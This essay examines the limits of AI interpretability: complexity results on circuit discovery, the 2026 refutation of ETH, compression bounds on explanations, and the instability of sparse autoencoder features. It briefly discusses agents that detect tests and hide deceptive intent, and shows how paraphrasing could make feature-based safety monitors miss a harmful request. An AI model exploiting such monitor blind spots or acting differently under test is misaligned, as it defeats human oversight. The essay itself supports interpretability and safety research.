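The halting problem applies again if we give the network unlimited memory. A Turing machine consists of a finite table of rules and an endless tape on which it can read and write symbols. A finite network can implement the table, so a model that could read from and write to unlimited memory could carry out any computation. No algorithm could then determine, for every such model, whether it would ever print the password.

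Exact arithmetic has the same effect, because a single activation could hold a number with as many digits as needed. The network could store a digit by dividing the number by ten and putting the new digit in the first decimal place, and read it back by multiplying by ten.

Real systems have neither unlimited memory nor exact arithmetic. An AI agent with access to files comes closer to unlimited memory than a chatbot does, but its disks are finite. Computer scientists often ignore such limits when they reason about ordinary computers, which is reasonable because a laptop has too many possible states to list. But a theorem about the idealised machine applies to a real one only after it is restated as a claim about how long a computation takes. One proven claim of this kind is that no general method can tell whether a program stops within t steps much faster than by running it for t steps. This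 result also bears on how short an explanation can be.

Popular arguments tend to skip this step. An essay in the newsletter Noetic Engines objects to the idea, which it attributes to the heads of AI companies, that researchers could build an "MRI for AI". It argues that Rice's theorem applies to networks capable of universal computation, so no amount of feature extraction or circuit tracing can guarantee a complete account of their future behaviour. It concludes that a fully predictable artificial general intelligence is provably impossible.

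No network on a real computer strictly meets the essay's condition. Even if one did, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a general method that fails on some programs may still work on that network. Engineers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification, although it is written in C, which can express any program. But they designed seL4 to make such a proof possible, and nobody designs trained networks that way, which may be a better reason for pessimism than Rice's theorem. With or without the theorem, the essay sensibly advises working on narrower problems, such as detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and assuming that some danger remains.

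### How hard it is to find a circuit

For real networks, then, the constraint is time. A method that takes n² steps on a network of n neurons takes 10,000 steps on 100 neurons. A method that tries every subset of the neurons takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Yavuz could test every subset because each group had only 12 neurons.

A cleverer method might avoid trying every subset. To find out when one is likely to exist, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, turned common questions about circuits into precise computational problems. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, networks made of plain layers of neurons, which also occur inside transformers. They classified the problems with the following terms:

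| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Polynomial time (P) | Some method's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² |
| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| NP-hard | A polynomial-time method for this problem would give one for every problem in NP |
| NP-complete | Both NP-hard and in NP |
| coNP | A computer can check a counterexample in polynomial time |
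| Σ₂ᵖ | The question has the form "is there a solution that works in every case?", so even checking a solution may be hard |
| #P | The task is to count solutions that are easy to check |
| Fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) | The running time is at most f(k)·nᶜ, so it can grow explosively only with some chosen number k |
| W[1]-hard | Probably not fixed-parameter tractable; this is the counterpart of NP-hard |

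Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local questions, about how a network behaves on particular known inputs, from global questions, about how it behaves on every possible input. A circuit is *sufficient* if, on its own, it gives the same output as the whole network.

| Problem | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
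| Find at most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that produce another input's output when patched in | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons such that every sufficient circuit contains one of them | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Check that the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
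| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not another | Polynomial time | Open |

Complexity theorists prove that a problem is hard by translating another hard problem into it. For example, Adolfi and colleagues use Clique, the problem of finding k points in a diagram that are all directly connected to one another (a clique). If a program can quickly turn any diagram into a network that has a small circuit exactly when the diagram has a clique, then a fast way to find small circuits would also be a fast way to find cliques.

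The local problem of finding a small sufficient circuit is in NP because we can check a proposed circuit by running it on the known input. The global problem is in a harder class because checking a circuit on every possible input could take far longer. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail on other inputs. It may, but we can explain those failures without the theorem, since a method that uses only a dataset has no information about inputs outside it.

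One of the easy problems is to find a circuit that gives the right output and has at least one neuron it can't do without. If researchers remove the neurons one at a time, in any order, at some point removing a single neuron must change the output from right to wrong, because the whole network gives the right output and, unless the output is trivial, an empty one doesn't. The circuit just before that removal is sufficient and needs that neuron. Finding it takes no more runs than there are neurons. In return for this speed, researchers accept a circuit that may contain many other neurons that do nothing, so Adolfi and colleagues call it *quasi-minimal*. They suggest that a popular automated method by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, which removes one component at a time if the behaviour hardly changes, is good at finding circuits of this kind but can't be expected to find the smallest ones.

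### Small circuits and approximate answers

Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a sufficient circuit remains W[1]-hard even when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, and the circuit must be small. Hard cases remain because the network's width can still grow. Patching is harder still by the same kind of measure. A related problem, finding the smallest part of an *input* that guarantees the network's answer, is hard even with one hidden layer.

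Checking for redundancy is an exception. To check a suspected set of 20 neurons, researchers need to test at most about a million combinations, however big the network is. This works for known inputs, but covering every possible input also requires the network to have few input neurons.

Approximation helps less than one might expect. For the smallest sufficient circuit, and for the smallest sets of neurons to remove, fix or patch, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the best one. Nor can such methods achieve every percentage margin a user might choose. These results don't exclude a method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as the smallest, which would be good enough for many purposes. They also concern only the circuit's size, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether the problems get easier if the circuit only has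 to match the network's output approximately.

A hard problem may still be solvable in practice. Researchers can translate any NP-complete problem into SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. Engineers have spent decades improving SAT solvers, which often do well on very large practical problems. Researchers can use this approach for the local circuit problems in NP, but probably not for the global problem of finding a small sufficient circuit.

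### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

All of this relies on assumptions that nobody has proved, and one of the standard assumptions in complexity theory turned out to be false in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, is about 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions on three variables each. According to ETH, there is a number c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on n variables. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves a formula with m conditions in time

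(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

As n grows, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any c. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. Others have since simplified the proof, including Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes their 18-page version.

The new algorithm doesn't speed up any search that people could run. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm's better version tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store.

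The refutation matters more for theory, because researchers had used ETH to prove that many other problems need a lot of time. Those proofs now rest on a false assumption, though Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true. Some of the conclusions are now known to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation gives faster algorithms for problems such as Independent Set, which involves finding points in a diagram with no lines between them. For problems where the chosen points must form a connected whole, including several the paper studies, the usual translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, and the new algorithm is too slow to help with that many. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem for similar reasons.

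The same obstacle probably applies to circuits. A formula describing a circuit search needs variables for the arithmetic as well as for the choice of neurons, and a network usually has many more connections than neurons. So even in theory, it isn't clear that the new algorithm improves on trying every subset of neurons.

### What the circuit results assume

The main argument of Adolfi and colleagues doesn't use ETH. For the NP-hard problems, the conclusion that no polynomial-time method exists depends on P ≠ NP, the unproven claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP is a weaker assumption than ETH because it excludes only polynomial-time methods. A method that took n^(log₂ n) steps would be compatible with it. On 1,000 neurons, that method would take about 10³⁰ steps, which is infeasible, but far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ needed to try every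 subset.

One reason to trust P ≠ NP even after ETH's failure is that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note, written two years earlier, that calls this reason more compelling than people's failure to find an algorithm, though still not a proof. The note contrasts P ≠ NP with two conjectures that have since failed, about the time needed to find three numbers that add up to zero and to find shortest routes. Only 15 to 20 problems were known to depend on each of those conjectures. The same reason gave ETH much less support, since a slightly faster algorithm for 3-SAT leaves many problems in NP no easier to solve.

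The claim that global circuit problems can't be translated efficiently into SAT depends on another unproved assumption, that NP and Σ₂ᵖ are different classes. If P equaled NP, the two classes would be the same.

The hardness results about small circuits depend on FPT ≠ W[1], the assumption that no algorithm finds cliques of size k among n points in time F(k)·nᶜ, with c the same for every k. Of the results here, they are the most closely connected to the refutation of ETH, because ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains. ETH can therefore no longer be used to support the assumption. Researchers had also asked whether the converse holds. If someone proved it, FPT would equal W[1], and these results would no longer exclude fast methods for small circuits. For now, complexity theorists still rely on the assumption. Two weeks after the refutation,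 Siam's *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* (2026) proved another problem W[1]-hard. For a bound that would once have cited ETH, Siam showed instead that any improvement would give an algorithm for 3-SAT even faster than the new ones. Others are looking for hypotheses to replace ETH, as in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026).

### Worst cases and trained networks

The usual reply to all these results is that they concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some networks, but those may be networks built to encode a puzzle, unlike any that training produces. SAT is the best precedent, since it is NP-complete, yet solvers handle many industrial problems easily. Random 3-SAT formulas are also easy to solve when they have few conditions per variable, and seem hardest near a threshold of about 4.27.

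One result from Adolfi and colleagues rules out a fast method that makes only a few mistakes. But the standard theorem behind such results covers only methods whose number of mistakes grows at most polynomially as networks get larger, while the number of possible networks grows exponentially. A method that failed on one network in a million would make far more mistakes than that, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

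They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree, and many of the circuits they find are unfaithful or larger than necessary. This evidence is weak because it doesn't show that a better fast method is impossible. Methods can disagree because a network contains several good circuits, as Méloux and colleagues found even when they searched exhaustively, and they can fail because they are poor methods.

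But the reply assumes that nobody is trying to make the network hard to analyse. Standard cryptographic assumptions imply that some hidden properties of a network can't be found efficiently, even by someone who has all the weights.

Researchers could test the reply on ordinary trained networks by translating local circuit problems into SAT, running a good solver on networks of increasing size, and measuring how quickly the running time grows. Slow growth for trained networks and fast growth for networks built to encode puzzles would be good evidence that training produces easy cases. Running the same test on networks with random weights would show whether training makes any difference. In networks small enough for an exhaustive search, researchers could also compare the circuits that fast methods find with the smallest ones that exist, and see whether the gap widens as the networks grow.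 The verification tools in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* could provide similar data for circuits that have to work over a whole range of inputs.

It would be harder to draw conclusions from a slow solver than from a fast one, because another solver might do better. But when an exact solver finishes, its answer is correct for that network, however hard the problem is in the worst case.

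## Whether a faithful explanation can be short enough to understand

Even if a solver found the smallest circuit behind some behaviour, that circuit might have a million connections, too many for anyone to hold in mind. A faster search wouldn't help if no shorter explanation were accurate. Whether one exists depends on the behaviour's description length, the number of bits needed to specify it. Most functions have no short description in any given language, because there are far more functions than short descriptions.

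### Counting the descriptions

A function that takes ten bits and returns yes or no has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible inputs. Each input can have either output, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. We can describe any of them in 1,024 bits by listing its outputs in order.

Now suppose we want descriptions of at most 1,000 bits. They can be English sentences, programs or diagrams, since a computer can store all of these as bits. There is one description with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits and so on, which makes

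1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1

descriptions in total. Each one specifies at most one function, so the share of functions with a description this short is less than 2¹⁰⁰¹/2¹⁰²⁴ = 1/2²³, or fewer than one in eight million. For nearly every function, then, no description saves even 24 bits on the full list of answers. A different language would give short descriptions to different functions, but never to more than this share of them.

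Accepting some mistakes doesn't change the result much. Suppose a description only has to be right for 90 per cent of the inputs. It then fits every function that differs from it on at most 102 inputs, which is fewer than 2⁴⁷⁹ functions. Together, all the descriptions of up to 500 bits therefore fit fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ × 2⁴⁷⁹ = 2⁹⁸⁰ functions, less than one in 17 trillion of all the possible functions.

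The count leaves open whether any particular function has a short description. "Answer yes if the first bit is 1" takes one line.

### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, considers explanations that are simpler than the model they explain. Rao treats a model as a function f and an explanation as another function g, with the same inputs and the same kind of outputs. The complexity K of a function is its Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation counts as understandable if its complexity is at most some limit k. The Complexity Gap Theorem states that if

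K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption. The theorem also covers mechanistic explanations, because an exact account of a network's steps gives its outputs too. Such an account may have to be much longer than K(f) if the network computes a simple function in a roundabout way.

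The theorem allows a large network to have a short exact explanation, because K(f) can be far smaller than the network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the training method and the random seed could in principle reproduce all of AlphaZero's weights, so it would count as an exact explanation under the theorem. But nobody could learn from reading it why AlphaZero plays one move rather than another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but no easier to understand.

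The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation gives at least one wrong answer, possibly for an input nobody will ever use. Rao infers that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. This follows for yes-or-no models more complex than the limit k if "error" means the worst mistake on any input, since one wrong answer then counts in full. It doesn't follow from the theorem if "error" means the average over the inputs people actually use. Rao also shows that a local explanation, which only has to be accurate for some inputs, can be much simpler than a global one.

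Rao also argues that explanations get exponentially longer as a model takes more inputs. We can approximate a smooth function by dividing each input's range into intervals and recording one output for each combination of intervals. With ten intervals per input, two inputs need 100 entries and 100 inputs need 10¹⁰⁰. But such a table is only one way to describe a function. For example, the average of 100 numbers is a smooth function of 100 inputs that can be described in one line.

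### Whether the valuable abilities are the unexplainable ones

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a stronger claim. Cheng assumes that if people could fully explain a language model, they could write readable rules that give its behaviour on every input. A computer following those rules would be an expert system, the kind of AI that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if–then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so the rules can't capture everything the model does. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are exactly what the rules leave out.

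The history of expert systems shows only that people couldn't write good enough rules by interviewing experts. The proof requires the stronger claim that *no* readable rules could match a language model. Researchers can also find rules by examining a network. They found the wave-based method for modular addition in a trained network, and interviews probably wouldn't have produced it.

Even if some of a model's abilities had no readable explanation, those might not be the valuable ones. Nearly all the functions in the counting argument are useless and have no short description. Modular addition is a useful function with a very short description.

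Cheng also gives a reason why rules should fail, using the story of Ding, a cook in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. When Ding carves an ox, the best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and all of these affect one another. Cheng argues that language and logic work with separate concepts and so can't capture quantities that vary continuously and together. But physicists use a one-line law of gravity to describe planets that all pull on one another. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable, because they can reduce the most dangerous gaps in people's understanding of a model.

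### Whether the quickest way to predict a system is to run it

Cheng cites a similar argument by the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram about *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to carry out all its steps. Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change at each step according to the colours of their neighbours. With some rules, changing one cell at the start can completely change the later pattern, and nobody knows a quicker way to work out the pattern after a million steps. Wolfram argues that if people insisted on machine learning they could understand, they would lose the power of such processes.

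Some critics of interpretability apply this idea to AI agents. An agent's behaviour, like an animal's, depends on many interactions between its internal states and its surroundings. The critics infer that the quickest way to predict what the agent will do is to run it in those surroundings. They cite the Human Brain Project, which had a budget of about $1.6 billion and did not produce a causally accurate model of a brain. The comparison is imperfect, because neuroscientists have less access to a brain than researchers have to a network.

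A more basic problem is that irreducibility concerns the time a prediction takes rather than the length of an explanation. The rule for a cellular automaton can fit on one line and explain every change exactly, even if predicting the pattern takes a million steps. A table of answers can be enormous and still supply any one of them immediately. So an irreducible agent could have a short, exact explanation that doesn't help anyone predict its actions quickly. No one has proved that AI agents are irreducible, either. The result on the time-limited halting problem doesn't prove it, because that result is about methods that must work for every program.

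The argument is also much weaker for coarse facts than for details. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's exact moves without doing much the same calculations, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will beat an amateur. In a mathematical example, researchers at the Alignment Research Center estimate a simple network's average output on random inputs by working out the statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. For networks with random weights, this is typically more efficient than running the network on a sample of inputs and averaging the outputs.

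The critics reply that coarse predictions are limited in scope, that an intention to deceive may depend on fine details, and that a prediction that holds in the laboratory may fail in a new setting. These objections could be right, but the results of running the agent in a test may also fail to hold in a new setting, especially if the agent detects the test. Running the agent in its real surroundings doesn't help someone who needs to know beforehand whether it will cause a disaster.

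### Why trained networks may be easier to describe

Trained networks are not typical functions. Someone who knew a typical ten-bit function's outputs for 1,000 of its 1,024 inputs would still have to guess the other 24. A network that does well on inputs it has never seen must therefore have learned some regularities, which make a shorter description possible. The design of networks may also make them easier to describe. *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) shows that repeatedly applying simple rules in a fully connected system produces a strong bias towards simple functions, and suggests that this is why neural networks favour simple models.

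A description of a model can be much shorter than its weights and still be very long. A language model stores many facts, such as people's birthdays, that don't follow from one another. Listing ten million of them at 20 bits each would take 25 million characters, or about forty books.

A long explanation of a network could be useful if each part made sense by itself, like an article in an encyclopaedia. This would require the network's parts to be fairly independent, which training does not usually reward.

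Even when every part of an explanation is readable, answering a question about the whole may also require reading many parts. Each line in a list of a random function's outputs is easy to read, but someone who wants to know whether the output is ever yes when the first three input bits are 0 may have to read 128 lines. Similarly, researchers might find a dangerous mechanism in a network by reading one part of an explanation, but to show that there is no such mechanism, they would have to read all of it or find a general reason that covers the whole network.

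### Things a network does that have no name

One plan for a long but readable explanation is to catalogue a network's features and check the list for anything dangerous. This plan assumes that a network represents everything it uses as directions in its activations, and that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls this assumption the *strong feature hypothesis*. He doubts that everything is represented this way, though he accepts that many things are.

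Some internal states may have a function but no meaning that can be expressed in terms of the inputs. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. Someone who looked at which texts made the counter go up would probably learn nothing, because the counter makes sense only as part of the procedure.

A network may also know something without representing it anywhere in particular. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge *tacit*. If AlphaZero chooses one move over another after searching many moves ahead, the choice comes from the whole search, and there may be no internal state that represents the reason. Dennett argued that some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that looked up a rule for everything it did would also need a rule for applying each rule, and so on without end.

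Smith also doubts that a longer catalogue is always better. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a large sparse autoencoder might list all nine combinations instead. That longer list would hide the fact that the network treats colour and shape separately.

Smith has since become more confident that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. If it is, researchers could check every feature in a catalogue and still miss a dangerous goal, even if the catalogue reconstructed all of the model's activity. But a short explanation might still exist in some other form. For example, AlphaZero searches many moves ahead and picks the move with the best expected result. That is a short and fairly accurate account of how it chooses, and it doesn't mention any features.

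### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the concepts that networks use. Some of these concepts will be new, but people may be able to learn them with good explanations and some effort. Others might be *alien concepts*, which no explanation could make understandable to people. The strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to a system's behaviour, and the weak principle is that they can understand most of it. Both apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

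They offer no argument for either version, but they compare the principle to the physicist David Deutsch's view that explanation is universal in the way computation is. Any general-purpose computer can run any program with enough time and memory, and perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can likewise understand any explanation.

This kind of universality would not be enough for the strong principle. A person with pencil and paper can already carry out every step of a language model's calculations. But a model with eight billion weights needs roughly eight billion multiplications to produce a token, which would take about 250 years at one per second, and the person still wouldn't know why the model produced that token. The strong principle is useful in practice only if there is a description that leaves out nothing important and that people can learn in a reasonable time with the help of notes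 and computers.

The weak principle is less demanding, but researchers have to decide how to measure "most". If a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million, researchers could understand 99.9 per cent of its behaviour and miss the harmful part. The length of an explanation also depends on how precise it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A rougher explanation could be much shorter because it could leave out a lot of noise that an extremely precise one would have to reproduce.

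### The no-coincidence principle

The Alignment Research Center is optimistic about a different kind of explanation, which starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 per cent, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

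The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits, which are circuits of logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. Take a circuit that turns 3n bits into another 3n bits, and call it *surprising* if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of those inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ended in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none at all would be about

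(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits are surprising for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit, for instance, always turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a proposed explanation and meets two conditions:

- For every surprising circuit, the program accepts some explanation whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
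- For 99 per cent of random circuits, the program accepts no explanation.

The conjecture requires that no circuit is surprising by pure luck, without any structure that could explain it. The checking program can be wrong about a few circuits, so the explanations don't have to be proofs. If the 99 per cent were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

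The calculation of the odds also assumes, without proof, that random reversible circuits with enough layers behave like random reshufflings of their inputs. Gowers conjectured that no efficient test could tell the two apart. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes the conjecture as wide open, since a proof would show that P ≠ NP.

A little evidence supports the center's conjecture. Neyman, a researcher there, reports that some small surprising circuits had obvious structure, although a small circuit has little room for anything subtle. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Anyone who accepts the assumption could therefore refute the conjecture by refuting one of those versions.

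The Alignment Research Center hopes that something similar is true of neural networks. A network with random weights would almost never predict text well, so when a trained network does, there should be a reason in its structure. But that reason might not help a human reader. An explanation of polynomial length can be longer than the circuit it explains, and the center wants explanations for computers to use, for example to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, rather than for people to understand.

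More recently, researchers at the Alignment Research Center have looked for a way to describe a network's structure without its noise. A long random string has no short description, yet "it's random" covers everything important about it. *Sophistication*, a measure that ignores this kind of randomness, is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of strings in which the given string is typical. A network whose weights took billions of bits to describe exactly could still have low sophistication. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also accepts that a network contains some things that nobody can or should explain, but it is hard to tell these apart from the things that matter. The center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and it considers continued failure to find one a serious warning sign.

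## How far the practical obstacles have yielded

Many interpretability failures occur because the tool gives an inaccurate picture of the network, rather than because no short explanation exists. Researchers can measure these failures and try to reduce them, and in 2026 they made real progress on some.

### Networks that stand in for the model

When researchers report that a model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, they have usually found it in a second network that stands in for part of the model. This stand-in may be a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the model's activations from a few features, or a transcoder, which also uses a few features but approximates the output of one of the model's multi-layer perceptrons from the same input. A language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. These labels are informative about the model only if the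 stand-in does what the model does.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether features survive when the input is reworded. They studied nine stand-ins for five language models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. In each sentence they picked a word with many meanings, reworded the sentence, and compared the 20 strongest features at that word before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of 20 that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33.

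| Change to the sentence | Lowest average overlap | Highest average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.37 (about 11 of 20 shared) | 0.79 (about 18) |
| Synonyms for all earlier content words | 0.18 (about 6) | 0.62 (about 15) |
| Full rewrite by a language model | 0.13 (about 5) | 0.54 (about 14) |

GPT-2's sparse autoencoder has all the lowest figures, and GPT-2's transcoder has or ties for all the highest. Both tools were used on the same model, so some of the instability probably comes from the tool, although the two cover different parts of GPT-2.

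These figures are for worst cases. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff measured the range of each activation across paraphrases, then searched within those ranges for the combination that changed the features most. That combination may not come from any real sentence. In their main example, someone asks a model how to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology. Within the ranges produced by swaps such as "somebody" for "someone", the search found activations for which all four dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have missed the request, but an attacker would still have to find words that produce such activations.

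### A guarantee about the error

A search can find bad cases but can't show that there are no worse ones, so Ladner and Althoff also calculated a guarantee. For a sparse autoencoder, they looked for the smallest number δ such that

|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

for every activation hᵢ and every combination h within the ranges, where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. They passed the whole set of combinations through the autoencoder at once. Wherever the calculation bends, they replaced the curve with a straight line and a margin of error wide enough to contain the curve. The result may overstate the worst error but can't understate it.

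The guaranteed error was below 1 at an early layer of GPT-2, which is similar to how much rewording changes the model's own activations, but it was much larger in later layers. The worst errors the search found also grew, so cautious arithmetic doesn't explain the increase.

Ladner and Althoff reduced the guaranteed bound on the error by about 90 per cent by retraining one of GPT-2's sparse autoencoders with a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible errors. The number of features active on a typical input also fell, from 74 to 14, which should make the result easier to read. The retraining helped with larger changes to the input but made the autoencoder less accurate close to the original sentence. When they allowed each activation to vary by only 0.01, the retrained version's typical bound was about 30, compared with 11 for the original.

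The features themselves hardly became more dependable. After retraining, Ladner and Althoff could prove that two or three of the top 20 would stay there throughout the range, but could not prove it for the rest. The true number could be higher, because their proof counts a feature only if fewer than 20 others could ever outrank it, and it assumes the others can all reach their maximums at once, which may never happen.

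Some of the change also comes from the model. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21 per cent of the paraphrases that replaced a single word. If the model is computing something different, an accurate tool should show different features. An autoencoder that showed the same 20 features for every input would be stable but useless. Dictionary synonyms can also change the meaning of a sentence, especially around words chosen for having many senses. To find out how much of the instability comes from the tool, researchers could test whether the features still change when a paraphrase leaves the model's own activations almost unchanged.

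Even a very accurate stand-in might have no feature for something dangerous. Ladner and Althoff suggest that an error that stays large despite training is a sign that the stand-in needs more features. Their guarantees also cover one layer at a time. To certify a whole model, they would have to show that every possible output of one block of layers falls within the range they have checked for the next, and for now those ranges are too small.

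### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A tool can also give a positive result on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a version of BERT whose weights were random. A probe given the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews could predict better than chance whether a sentence was positive. This is probably because random layers scramble the words without erasing them, so a sentence containing "dreadful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb". The probe was using information already in the reviews, which the network had not processed in any useful way.

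Other methods have the same weakness. Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers and found that the features scored about as high on an automatic interpretability test as features from trained transformers. Flexible alignment maps can likewise find an algorithm in a network with random weights.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with fresh random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the test gives

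p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

A small p means that a network with random weights would rarely do so well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. So the test can take little compute, and it doesn't require training another model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three uses of probes, comparing each trained network with 100 random copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third use was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. Before the first layer, the numbers that represent each token already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location.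 Random layers reduced this to 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones and were clearly distinguishable from them by the final layer.

BERT may well still represent sentiment, but a probe's accuracy, compared only with guessing, was poor evidence for it. Comparison with random networks corrects this mistake and takes little extra work. It does not help choose between two explanations that both do much better on the trained network than on random ones.

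### Going back to neurons

Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practice. *Methodological disaster zone*, on the website of Stanford's Chris Potts, notes that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of steering models and detecting concepts. Researchers had turned to them because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations, so that one neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts.

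Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, argues that this explanation was largely wrong. Cammarata helped establish it while at OpenAI and now works for Goodfire, an interpretability company. The best-known example was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an article in MIT Technology Review. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later design improvements, and nearly all the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

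The figures for language models have changed even more. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were unexplained. The two projects used different models, tools and definitions, so the increase doesn't measure progress in any one of these.

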